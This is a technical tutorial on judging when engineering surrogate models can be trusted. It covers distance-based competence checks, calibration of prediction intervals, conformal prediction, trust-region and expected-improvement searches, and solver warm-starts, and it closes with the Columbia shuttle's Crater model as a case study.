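Another option is to measure distance between the features that a neural surrogate calculates internally. *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026) does this for the grain structure of metals, using a layer whose distance score corresponds closely to prediction error. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) calculates three similarity scores from a network's features and accepts a design if at least two are within their thresholds. However, if the network has learned to ignore a variable, all three scores miss differences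 in it, because designs that differ only in that variable have the same features and therefore a distance of zero.

### Learning where a surrogate is competent

Some methods learn from a surrogate's errors. *SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that aircraft simulations usually respond smoothly to small design changes. The method makes small random changes to each validation design and records how strongly the network's prediction and its gradient respond. A classifier then learns which patterns of sensitivity accompany large errors.

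The method was tested on three aircraft quantities, each with 15 design variables, 2,259 training designs and 1,960 test designs. An error counted as large if it exceeded the upper end of a 99% confidence interval estimated for the surrogate's error.

| Quantity | Test designs with large errors | Share of them caught | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | about 23 | 91% | 72% |
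| Time to climb | about 103 | 93% | 70% |
| Runway length needed | about 22 | 73% | 76% |

Replacing the flagged predictions with simulations reduced the overall error by 47%, 45% and 12% respectively. A simpler check, which compared a Gaussian process's prediction with the results of neighbouring designs, caught only 2% to 10% of that surrogate's large errors. This comparison favours SmOOD somewhat, because the two checks monitored different surrogates. The Gaussian process's own standard deviation was no larger for designs with large errors than for the others.

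These results are good, but two of them rest on fewer than 25 designs with large errors. The simulated designs also came from Latin hypercube sampling, not from an optimizer. The test therefore shows that the method can identify ordinary designs that the surrogate predicts poorly, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would work on designs like Lei and colleagues' airfoils.

Distance scores need the training data, which a company that buys a surrogate may not have. *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models* (Shah, 2021) proposes querying a simulator to find the region where such a surrogate is accurate enough. The algorithm borrows from trust-region optimization, which expands a region while a model's predictions are accurate and shrinks it when they are not. This may take many simulator runs, so the paper also discusses what to do when few or none are available.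 Its abstract gives no test results.

Extrapolation validation, which holds out the highest or lowest 20% of one variable, can show which variables matter for a distance score. Yu and colleagues applied it to models that predict the softening temperatures of 1,321 polyimide plastics from 29 descriptors of their structure. The average error was about 20 °C for linear models, a neural network and a Gaussian process, and about 40 °C for tree-based and nearest-neighbour models. A support vector machine had large errors even slightly below the training range of three descriptors, but stayed accurate well above the range of another. A single distance threshold for all 29 descriptors would hide this difference.

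Nguyen and colleagues' GeoQ combines several of these ideas and predicts the size of the error instead of giving only a warning:

estimated error = known error at the nearest reference design + learned correction

To learn the correction, the method retrains the surrogate with whole clusters of training designs left out and records how much the error grows with distance and direction. The correction is meant to be large enough to cover this growth 95% of the time. A separate nearest-neighbour score, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, shows whether the new design's position relative to the data resembles the cases used to learn the correction. A design that passes this check may still have a large error, but the estimate of that error is supported by similar cases.

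In a one-variable test, the surrogate's training data covered only the middle half of the range. GeoQ's error estimate tracked the real error as it grew outside that half. The other tests covered chaotic equations, weather forecasts and fluid mixing, so GeoQ still needs to be tested on designs proposed by an optimizer. Nguyen and colleagues note that the estimate does not include any difference between the simulator and the real system.

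### Changes that shape does not reveal

A distance between shapes does not measure any other difference between designs. After Nerrise and colleagues' scaling, a full-size car and an exact quarter-scale model have a Chamfer distance of zero, but at the same air speed the model's Reynolds number is a quarter of the car's. Hinged and clamped columns can also have the same shape but different buckling loads. Differences like these help explain why closeness in shape did not predict whether pretraining would help on a new set of vehicles.

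The engineer should therefore check the conditions separately. Boundary conditions, solver and turbulence model should match those in the training data exactly, because there is no meaningful distance between, say, two turbulence models. For continuous conditions such as the Reynolds number, the engineer can check whether the value falls within the range of the training data.

The physics can change even when conditions match those in the training data. In the thin-panel example, the buckling pattern changed between neighbouring training panels, so any threshold based on their spacing would have missed the change.

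## Prediction intervals and what they guarantee

A distance score can indicate that a design is unusual, but an engineer comparing a predicted drag coefficient of 0.2890 with a limit of 0.2920 needs to know how far off the prediction might be. A prediction interval gives a range with a target coverage, such as 0.2866 to 0.2914 at 90%. If the method works as intended, about nine in ten of its intervals contain the value the simulator would return. Engineers usually get the range from a Gaussian process's variance, disagreement among several neural networks, or the surrogate's errors on held-out designs.

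### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process's 90% interval is its mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. The standard deviation grows with distance from the samples at a rate set by the kernel. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show how much the choice of kernel matters in extrapolation. They trained surrogates of a ship's gas turbine at speeds up to 21 knots and tested them at 24 to 27 knots. With a squared-exponential kernel, the 95% intervals covered every test value but were twice as wide as the output's range. Choosing kernels by their performance on the training data narrowed the intervals to 1.4 times the range, but coverage fell to 80%. On a dataset of heating loads in buildings, the same method raised coverage from 8% to 48%, so the training data cannot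 be used to tell which kernel will work outside their range.

A deep ensemble is a group of networks of the same type, trained from different random starting weights. The engineer uses their average as the prediction and their spread as the measure of uncertainty. The spread is large where the training data allow several different fits, but it misses any error that all the networks share. If K networks share an error of b, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of s, their average has a typical error of

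√(b² + s²/K)

while their spread is only about s. With b at 20 counts, s at 5 counts and five networks, the typical error is 20 counts and the spread is 5.

Far from the data, the error that an ensemble's networks share can be much larger than their disagreement. In the earlier x² example, a ReLU network predicted 171 at x = 30 instead of 900. Other ReLU networks that fit the same data well will have nearly the same value and slope at the edge of the training range. If the slopes of five such networks lie between 5.8 and 6.2, their predictions at x = 30 differ by at most about 11, but all are more than 700 too low. Rocha and colleagues measured the same effect on the function 1/r². At values of r outside the training data, the ensemble's disagreement was only 0.09 times its error.

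### How to test calibration

Intervals are calibrated if their actual coverage matches the target. The basic test is to count how many held-out designs have true values inside their intervals, ideally at several targets, such as 50%, 80% and 90%. A small test set gives only a rough estimate. If the true coverage is 90%, the intervals will usually contain the true values for between 41 and 49 of 50 test designs.

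If a method predicts a standard deviation, the engineer can also divide each error by the standard deviation predicted for that point. The root-mean-square of these ratios should be close to 1. A value of 3 means the errors are typically three times as large as predicted. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by 3 corrects the average scale.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tried this correction on surrogates that predict pressure and friction on a car's surface. They trained the surrogates only on fastbacks, then tested them on fastbacks, notchbacks and estates. The correction factors came from 100 other fastbacks. They compared an ensemble of five networks, a network that ends in a Gaussian process, and dropout, which runs one network 20 times, switching off random parts each time. The table shows the share of surface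 values inside the 95% intervals.

| Method | Fastbacks, uncorrected | Fastbacks, corrected | Notchbacks, corrected | Estates, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The Gaussian process's good result before correction had little to do with how it measures distance from the training data. Its own standard deviation was less than a tenth of the total, and nearly all the rest came from an extra term that the network learned from its training errors.

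A single correction factor cannot widen the intervals specifically where the errors are larger. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% larger on estate cars than on fastbacks, but its predicted standard deviation was only 11% larger. The mismatch was much worse for airfoils at angles of attack up to 2.5 degrees outside the training range. Even after correction, the typical error was 4.7 times the predicted standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout.

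Coverage alone also rewards wide intervals. An interval from 0 to 1 would cover the drag coefficient of every car and help nobody. The interval score balances the two:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

Here α is the allowed share of misses, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval 48 counts wide, the score is 48 if the true value is inside and 148 if it is 5 counts outside.

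Finally, average coverage can hide poor coverage for some groups of designs. If 90% intervals cover all the saloons in a test set and 80% of an equal number of estates, overall coverage is exactly 90%. In Tangsali and colleagues' crash simulations, the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large on two of the seven held-out designs as on the other five, but its predicted standard deviation was practically the same for both groups.

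### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction takes the width of the interval directly from the surrogate's errors. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) credits the method to papers from 2002 and 2018. It has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate without m of the simulated designs.
2. Calculate the absolute error on each of those m designs.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
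4. Add and subtract that error, the margin, from every new prediction.

With 48 held-out designs and a 90% target, (m + 1)(1 − α) is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1, which rounds up to k = 45. If the 45th smallest error is 24 counts (0.0024), the interval for a prediction of 0.2890 runs from 0.2866 to 0.2914.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the new design comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so that any of the 49 could equally well have been the new one. The new design's error is then equally likely to take any of the 49 places in the ranking. It is within the margin if it takes one of the first 45, which happens with probability 45/49, or 91.8%. Using the 44th error as the margin would give 89.8%, just short of the target.

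This argument holds for any type of surrogate and any distribution of its errors. A poor surrogate still gets valid intervals, but they are wide. The held-out set cannot be very small, because k must not exceed m. A 90% interval needs at least 9 held-out designs, a 95% interval needs 19, and a 99% interval needs 99.

The 91.8% is an average over all the sets of 48 designs that the engineer might have held out. If the errors in the held-out set happen to be unusually small, the margin will be too narrow, and the engineer will apply it to every later prediction. With 48 designs, there is a 28% chance that the true coverage is below 90% and about a 6% chance that it is below 85%.

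The held-out cases must also be separate designs. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated a surrogate on records from jet engines that also appeared in its training data, its 95% intervals covered only 90% of the records from new engines. Calibrating on engines kept entirely out of training raised the coverage to 96%. For the airliner, with ten angles of attack per shape, 48 cases would come from only about five shapes, which is much less evidence than 48 independent designs.

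A constant margin is inefficient if the surrogate is more accurate for some designs than for others. The engineer can instead divide each held-out error by a predicted error size σ(x), find the k-th smallest ratio q, and use the interval ŷ ± qσ(x). A Gaussian process or an ensemble can provide σ(x). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes that it can also come from a second neural network trained to predict the first one's error.

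### Conformal intervals for car aerodynamics

In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to DrivAerML with a 90% coverage target. They used 400 cars for training and calibration and 50 for the final test.

For drag, their network predicts a lower limit, a middle value and an upper limit, and they use held-out errors to set how far to widen each limit. To use all the data, they divided the 400 cars into five groups, trained on four groups at a time and recorded the errors on the fifth. They pooled the 400 held-out errors and trained a final network on all 400 cars. Its limits covered 84% of the test cars before widening and 94% afterwards. With 50 test cars, 94% is statistically compatible with a true coverage of 90%.

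Jia and colleagues also recalculated the margins 500 times, each time using 200 randomly chosen cars for calibration and 200 for evaluation. Average coverage was close to 90% with or without pooling. Pooling cut the standard deviation of coverage from 10.41 to 3.10 percentage points but raised the average interval width from 250 to 316 counts. Sampling 200 cars for each purpose would alone produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the pooled intervals' coverage was about as stable as it could be. The strict proof does not cover this procedure, because the errors come from five networks and the predictions from a sixth. The sixth network had more training data, so the margins are more likely to be too wide than too narrow.

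On the test cars, the drag intervals were 227 counts wide on average. The network's RMSE and R² imply that drag had a standard deviation of about 180 counts across these cars, so the intervals can distinguish good designs from bad ones but not two similar designs. To compare two versions of a car, the engineer should calibrate on errors in predicted differences, because the errors in the two predictions partly cancel.

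### Surface points and whole cars

Jia and colleagues compared three kinds of margin for surface pressure. A uniform margin is the same at every point. A locally scaled margin is wider where the network predicts larger errors, such as around the wheels. For the third, they took the 90th percentile of the scaled errors on each calibration car and set the margin wide enough to cover that value for about 90% of the cars.

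| Margin for pressure | Surface points covered | Average width compared with uniform | Test cars with less than 90% of their points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92.90% | | 2 of 50 |
| Locally scaled | 90.27% | −22.68% | 15 of 50 |
| Scaled and set by car | 92.79% | −12.71% | 6 of 50 |

Part of the 22.68% reduction in interval width comes from lower coverage, since the uniform margin covered more points than required. When Jia and colleagues used ordinary splits without pooling, the uniform and locally scaled margins both covered almost exactly 90% of points, and local scaling narrowed the intervals by only 9.15%.

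The last column shows why coverage averaged over surface points is a poor guide to a whole vehicle. Errors on the same car are related, so if a network predicts the flow behind a car badly, its intervals will miss many points on that car. Intervals that covered every point on 45 cars and none on the other five would still average 90%. When the margin is set by car, about 5 of 50 cars should fall below 90% coverage, close to the 6 observed.

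Even if the intervals cover 90% of the points on a car, all the misses can be at the rear, where they could change the drag considerably. The engineer also can't get an interval for drag by treating the errors at different points as independent. When 10,000 equal patches each contribute to drag with an error of 1%, the total is off by 0.01% if the errors are independent and by 1% if they are all the same. Tangsali and colleagues calculated drag separately from each network in their ensemble, which preserves the correlations between errors. The predicted standard deviation of drag was 15 to 22 times as large as when they assumed the errors were independent.

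### Extrapolation breaks the guarantee

If the held-out cars have spoiler angles between 0 and 10 degrees, their errors don't show how wrong the surrogate will be for a car with a spoiler at 20 degrees. The new car isn't exchangeable with the held-out cars, so the ranking argument doesn't apply. The margin stays at 24 counts even if the surrogate is off by 150 counts at that angle.

Lawal and colleagues tested prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets, three of them from simulators. On randomly held-out cases, conformal intervals with a 95% target contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. The team then tested five of the datasets on conditions beyond the training range, and the other two on a new engine fault or a new season. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval, which include Gaussian processes,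 ensembles and three conformal methods. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, these methods averaged 46% coverage.

In the heating-load data, for example, the training buildings had glazing areas of up to 25%, and the test buildings had 40%. A tree-based surrogate predicted the same heating loads for the test buildings as for those with 25% glazing. Its predictions averaged 22.8 kWh/m², while the simulated loads averaged 25.4. The conformal margin was based on the small errors at lower glazing, so the intervals contained the simulated load for only 3% to 4% of the test buildings.

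The ensembles' intervals were too narrow, covering only 60% of test values on average, but they tended to be wider where the errors were larger. An engineer could therefore still use an ensemble's spread to decide which designs to simulate first.

### Choosing the best design breaks it too

Selection can break exchangeability even when every candidate comes from the same source as the held-out designs. Ma and Zhao tested this on machine-learning configuration problems, using 120 evaluated candidates to calibrate a conformal lower bound that allowed 20% of values to fall below it. The bound worked as intended on fresh random candidates, where 12% to 23% of values fell below it. For the champion of a pool of 100, the share ranged from 0% to 99% across 16 combinations of task, surrogate and training data. When the bound was instead calibrated on 120 champions, using the audit described earlier,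 at most 15% of values fell below it.

The optimizer's curse explains the wide range. Suppose a surrogate's drag errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 14 counts. Adding 12 counts to each prediction then gives an upper bound that holds for 80% of randomly chosen cars. If 100 cars have equal drag, the lowest prediction is too low by 35 counts on average, and that car's true drag almost always exceeds the bound. If true drag varies across the cars with a standard deviation of 100 counts, the lowest prediction is too low by only 5 counts on average, and the bound fails about 31% of the time.

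The conformal bound happened to be conservative enough to hold for champions in 6 of 16 combinations, but it was not useful there. On average, it guaranteed only that the champion was better than 68% of candidates, compared with 84% for the bound calibrated on champions.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more weight to held-out designs that resemble the new ones. The weight of a design x is

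w(x) = density of new designs at x / density of held-out designs at x

The total weight includes the weight of the new design, whose error is unknown. Suppose 48 held-out designs each have a weight of 1. If the new design has a weight of 5, the held-out designs make up 48/53, or 90.6%, of the total, so the largest held-out error sets the width of the 90% interval. If the new design has a weight of 6, they make up only 88.9%, so the method returns an infinite interval.

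This correction assumes that the held-out designs cover the whole region of new designs, at least sparsely, and that the engineer knows the weights. It also assumes that the same design still gives the same output, so changing the turbulence model would invalidate the correction even if the design variables stayed the same.

Lawal and colleagues found that the method works when these assumptions roughly hold. When the new conditions overlapped with the old ones, it covered 95% of the cases for which it gave a finite interval. But on the smallest dataset, it returned infinite intervals for 76% of cases. Using the exact weights instead of estimated ones did not help, because too few held-out cases resembled the new ones. In extrapolation, it returned infinite intervals for 98% of cases. An infinite interval is the right answer when the data contain no relevant errors, but on a dataset of concrete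 strength, the few finite intervals covered only 67% of cases.

Other methods correct for selection. Ma and Zhao recommend work by Jin and Ren on conformal bounds that remain valid for top-ranked candidates, provided the held-out and candidate designs are exchangeable before the selection. A search that creates new candidates from earlier predictions can violate this condition. Adaptive conformal methods widen or narrow the intervals as new true values arrive, so they need ongoing simulations and cannot correct the intervals for the first predictions in a new region.

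### Coverage of the simulator's output

All the coverage figures for cars in this section compare predictions with simulations. For the hypothetical car from the first section, the interval from 0.2866 to 0.2914 contains the simulator's value of 0.291 but lies 66 counts above the real value of 0.280.

DrivAerML's simulation method overpredicted drag by 190 counts in its wind-tunnel comparison. Jia and colleagues' drag intervals extend only about 114 counts to either side of their centre on average, so an interval of that size centred exactly on the simulated value would exclude the measured one.

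To get a conformal interval for the real car, the engineer has to calculate the held-out errors against measurements. With nine measured cars, the 90% margin is the largest of the nine errors, and it is valid only if the new car is exchangeable with those nine.

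## Checking and correcting predictions with the simulator

Prediction intervals are least reliable for designs far from the training data and for designs chosen because their predictions were good. A search tends to propose both kinds, so the engineer needs to run the simulator again. The engineer can use the results to add training data, test each step of a search, or correct individual predictions.

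### Simulating where the surrogate is promising or uncertain

Repeatedly simulating the design with the best prediction and refitting the surrogate adds training data, but the search can get stuck at a local minimum. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) give a one-variable example in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*. A Gaussian process fitted to five samples has its minimum at x = 2.8, where the true function has only a local minimum. Repeated sampling there locates that minimum very accurately but never explores the rest of the range.

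They recommend simulating the design with the highest expected improvement instead. This is the average amount by which a design would beat the best one simulated so far, counting a worse result as zero:

expected improvement = (f_min − ŷ) Φ(u) + s φ(u), where u = (f_min − ŷ) / s

Here f_min is the lowest simulated value so far, ŷ is the prediction, s is its standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions. Suppose the best simulated car has 2,800 counts of drag.

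| Candidate | Predicted drag | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,790 counts | 5 counts | 10.0 counts |
| B | 2,805 counts | 40 counts | 13.6 counts |

The engineer would simulate B first, even though its predicted drag is higher than that of the best car so far. If B turns out to have 2,830 counts, there is nothing more to learn from it, and A probably comes next. In Jones and colleagues' example, the method samples x = 2.8 first and then x = 8.8.

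The method starts with about ten simulations per design variable. The engineer then leaves out each sample in turn, predicts it from the others, and checks that the error is within about three predicted standard deviations. If the errors are larger, fitting the logarithm of the output sometimes helps. The search stops when the highest expected improvement falls below 1% of the best value found. For a car with 2,800 counts of drag, 1% is 28 counts, so an engineer making late refinements would need a much stricter limit.

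On four test functions, the search stopped after 28 to 84 evaluations, with true errors of 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.7% and 1.9%. Jones and colleagues explain that it can stop too early because the standard deviation does not include the uncertainty in the kernel's fitted parameters, and because the formula includes the gain from only one more simulation. Requiring the search to meet the 1% limit twice in a row reduced the two larger errors to 0.5% and 0.6%.

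Jones and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that if the function is continuous, an endless search would eventually sample arbitrarily close to every design. Even if they are right, an engineer cannot infer from this how good the result will be after 100 simulations.

### Limiting each step to a trust region

Expected improvement allows the search to jump anywhere in the design space. A trust-region method keeps each step within a set distance of a design that the engineer has already simulated. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted the method to engineering surrogates. The search finds the surrogate's best design within the region, simulates it, and calculates

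ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

Suppose the current car has its spoiler at 6 degrees and the region extends 2 degrees either way. The surrogate predicts that moving the spoiler to 8 degrees will cut drag by 20 counts, but the simulator gives a cut of only 4, so the ratio of simulated to predicted improvement is 0.2. If the engineer has chosen to halve the region's radius whenever this ratio is below 0.25, the radius shrinks to 1 degree. Because drag fell, 8 degrees becomes the new centre, and the next step must stay between 7 and 9 degrees. If drag had risen, the centre would have stayed at 6 degrees and the region would still have shrunk.

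When the ratio is high, the region grows. Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds, which would have kept the region in this example the same size. Dakota, an optimization toolkit developed at Sandia National Laboratories, follows the same procedure in its *surrogate_based_local* method, and its *trust_region* settings let the user choose both thresholds.

A surrogate can be inaccurate even when the ratio is high. If it predicts a saving of 20 counts and the simulator gives 60, the ratio is 3 and the region grows, although the prediction was off by 40 counts. The ratio also tests the surrogate only as far as the step went. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) describes a rule that cuts the radius sharply after a failure, because a step much shorter than the radius leaves most of the region untested.

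### When a trust-region search converges

Alexandrov and colleagues show that the search converges if the surrogate's value and gradient match the simulator's at the centre of every region. The simulator's output must also vary smoothly and have a lower limit, the surrogate's curvature must stay bounded, and each step must achieve a reasonable share of the improvement that the gradient predicts. The search then approaches a stationary point, usually a local optimum, where small changes no longer improve the design. Mathematicians call this convergence "global" because it holds from any starting design, but the search may not find the best design overall.

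A surrogate trained once and never updated will generally fail the matching condition. Suppose drag rises by 1 count per degree at the centre, but the surrogate predicts that it falls by the same amount. Every step predicted to reduce drag then increases it, and shrinking the trust region does not help because the predicted slope has the wrong sign at any radius. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) warns that its trust-region algorithm could keep rejecting candidates forever.

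Adding 2 counts to the surrogate's prediction for each degree from the centre would correct the slope. According to *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018), an added or multiplied correction can make any low-fidelity model meet the matching condition, but only if the simulator's gradient is practical to compute. For a car with 16 shape variables, estimating the gradient by changing one variable at a time takes 16 extra simulations per step. *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search* (2026) describes an alternative that fits a simple model to samples in the region. This works without exact gradients, provided the model's error shrinks fast enough as the region shrinks.

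Noise limits how small the trust region can usefully be. If averaging noise has a standard deviation of 7.5 counts per simulation, the difference between two simulations has a standard deviation of about 11 counts, so the ratio of simulated to predicted gain is almost meaningless when the predicted gain is 2 counts. *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) therefore sets a minimum radius. It also adds every simulated candidate, including those rejected, to the surrogate's data.

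*A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues, 2025) defines the trust region by a bound on the surrogate's relative error instead of by distance. If a candidate would not be good enough even with the most favourable error the bound allows, the method rejects it without a simulation. But the exact bound depends on a property of the simulator's response that nobody can calculate. The method uses the same property of the surrogate instead, whose value can never be larger than the true one, so the resulting bound may be too small.

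### Using the prediction as a solver's starting point

In expected improvement and trust-region methods, each simulation is a complete run from the usual starting point. If the surrogate predicts the whole flow field, the solver can start from that prediction instead and finish sooner.

A steady flow solver looks for a field U that satisfies R(U) = 0. U lists the pressure, velocity and other flow values in every mesh cell, and the residual R measures how far they violate the discretized equations. Lei and colleagues proceed as follows:

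1. The surrogate predicts the complete field, including the turbulence variable.
2. The solver calculates the residual R.
3. It solves J s = −R approximately for a correction s, where J describes how the residual changes with the field.
4. It adds all or part of s to the field and recalculates the residual.
5. It repeats the correction until the residual is at most 10⁻⁸ of its value for a uniform flow, or the time runs out.

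This is a form of Newton's method, which converges very quickly near a solution. For the equation u² = 2, it brings the error below 10⁻¹¹ in three steps when started at 1.5 and in ten when started at 100. For equations as complicated as those of fluid flow, a poor starting guess can also make the method stall or diverge.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on 16,399 transonic cases, nearly all with airfoils farther from the training data than their distance threshold. The first row of the table gives squared errors, so we take the square root to find that the typical field error fell by a factor of about 1,600.

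| | Surrogate alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median mean-squared field error | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Drag error exceeded in 5% of cases | 47 counts | 0.024 counts |
| Lift coefficient error exceeded in 5% of cases | 0.056 | 0.000036 |

With a limit of 12 seconds of solver time per case, 15,866 cases (96.75%) met the residual target. For the other 533, the method returned either an unfinished field or a revised surrogate prediction. The error figures include these cases, but they have little effect on a median. An engineer can identify them by their residuals and give them more time or restart them from a uniform flow. The share of cases that meet the target may be lower in a real search, because the benchmark contains only cases that the ordinary solver had already solved.

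When the solver made too little progress or the residual rebounded, the surrogate used the current field to predict a new starting point. It made these second predictions in 812 cases, which raised the share that converged from 70.9% to 84.6%.

### How much time the method saves

In 200 matched runs, the median solver time was 5.8 times shorter when the solver started from the surrogate's prediction than from a uniform start. The median residual reached its target in 1.76 seconds instead of 10.10. Starting from the solution for the most similar training case took 9.22 seconds, so nearly all the benefit came from the surrogate adapting the flow to the new shape.

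A surrogate trained on only about 1,000 simulations reduced the time to 2.90 seconds. If each training simulation took 10.10 seconds, this surrogate would have to be used on about 1,400 new cases to save as much time as its training simulations took. For the full surrogate, trained on almost 90,000 simulations, the figure would be about 110,000 cases.

The method also worked on three-dimensional wings with meshes of about 3.5 million cells. It met a looser residual target of 10⁻⁶ in 1,081 of 1,085 cases. In 60 matched pairs where both solvers converged, the median speed-up was 5.2×.

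In a search for low-drag airfoils, Lei and colleagues first corrected the surrogate's prediction for every candidate. This was 6.7 times faster than ordinary simulation, and the final designs averaged 14 counts less drag than those from a search with the surrogate alone. They then had the surrogate rank the 32 new candidates in each generation and corrected only the top four. The other candidates could not become parents of later designs. This approach was 17.3 times faster than ordinary simulation, but the final designs had 2.7 counts more drag than those from full correction.

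### What a small residual does not show

Calculating the residual once, as a warning, takes far less time than correcting the field, but fields with similar residuals can have very different errors. When Lei and colleagues compared surrogate predictions with unfinished simulations at matched residuals, the median squared error of the simulations was 42 times that of the predictions. An engineer should therefore set the warning threshold using the surrogate's own residuals and errors on held-out designs. The check also requires a prediction for every cell and variable in the solver, so it does not work for a surrogate that predicts only drag or surface pressure.

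A converged solution still contains errors from the solver's turbulence model and mesh. The tiny errors Lei and colleagues report are relative to the same solver's results, not to wind-tunnel measurements.

Near stall, a solver may also reach different flows from different starting points, so convergence does not guarantee that it has found the right one. Rerunning the final design from a uniform flow is a useful check, which Lei and colleagues applied to the designs their searches selected. Their method applies only to steady solutions. The time-averaged flow from a scale-resolving simulation does not satisfy the equations that govern the flow at each moment, so its residual would not fall to zero even if the average were exact.

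### Choosing between the methods

| | Expected improvement | Trust region | Surrogate as starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About ten simulations per variable, then one for each added design | One simulation per step, plus any needed for gradients | About a fifth to a sixth of a normal simulation per design in Lei and colleagues' tests |
| Guarantee | None after a limited number of simulations | Approaches a stationary point if the matching and smoothness conditions hold | Solves the simulator's equations to a set tolerance if it converges |
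| Access to the solver | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs, and gradients for the standard guarantee | Ability to load a starting field and read the residual |

Giacomini and Díez note that many simulators, such as commercial programs with secret source code, let users see only the inputs and outputs. Expected improvement suits these simulators, especially when there are few variables and possibly several optima. A trust region is better for improving a design that is already good. Starting the solver from a prediction makes sense when a team needs accurate results for thousands of designs and can connect the surrogate to the solver.

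### When a prediction can stand unchecked

Under Ma and Zhao's rule, an engineer doesn't need to check a prediction used only to decide what to simulate next. If a conclusion depends on the prediction, the engineer can skip the check only if three conditions hold: the conclusion would be the same anywhere within the surrogate's margin of error, the engineer has measured that margin on designs chosen in the same way as the new one, and the new design passes the checks on distance and operating conditions.

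For example, suppose a car's drag coefficient must stay below 0.2920 and the prediction margin is 0.0024 either way. A prediction of 0.2890 is safely within the limit, since its interval reaches only 0.2914. The interval for a prediction of 0.2905 reaches 0.2929, so that car needs a simulation. If the limit applies to the real car, the engineer must also allow for the simulator's bias.

A small surrogate error can hide a constraint violation when a design is close to the limit. One of Lei and colleagues' airfoils had to have a pitching moment coefficient of at least −0.092. The surrogate predicted −0.09181, which met the limit by 0.00019, but the simulator returned −0.09226, which violated it. The surrogate's error was only about 0.5%, but that was more than twice the predicted margin.

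The engineer should always simulate the final design, because one more run costs little compared with building the wrong design. The engineer should also simulate a random sample of the predictions that were accepted without simulation. If all 59 predictions in a sample fall within their margins, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the predictions accepted this way fall outside theirs.

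## Stating a model's limits so that its users heed them

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage using Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Crater was a fast model fitted to limited test data, though not a surrogate for a simulator. The engineers used it far outside those data and concluded that the damage did not threaten the crew. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

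### How Crater's limits got lost

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers adapted the Crater model from a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid impacts and checked it against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. Nobody believed larger objects could hit the shuttle, so nobody tested them. The investigators' best estimate for the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test projectile. During the flight, the engineers thought the foam was 640 times the size of that projectile, but most of Crater's inputs were within their validated ranges.

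| Input to Crater | Validated range | Value used for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 |

If the other inputs in the table stay the same, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. Increasing the diameter from 2 inches to 6 therefore triples the predicted depth, but no test had shown whether real damage grows in the same way.

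Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which suggested that hot gas could burn through the wing. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overpredicted the damage in the calibration tests and did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had used only small projectiles, and nobody had checked whether the stronger layer would stop such a large block of foam.

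The engineers used a similar formula, calibrated on ice, for the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's leading edge. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers concluded without further analysis that the foam would not penetrate at that angle.

According to the investigators' summary, published by Spaceflight Now, the fatal breach was in the leading edge, so even a perfect prediction of tile damage would have missed it. The accident is therefore weak evidence about Crater's accuracy but much stronger evidence about how people treat a model outside its limits. Both formulas gave alarming results, which the engineers explained away.

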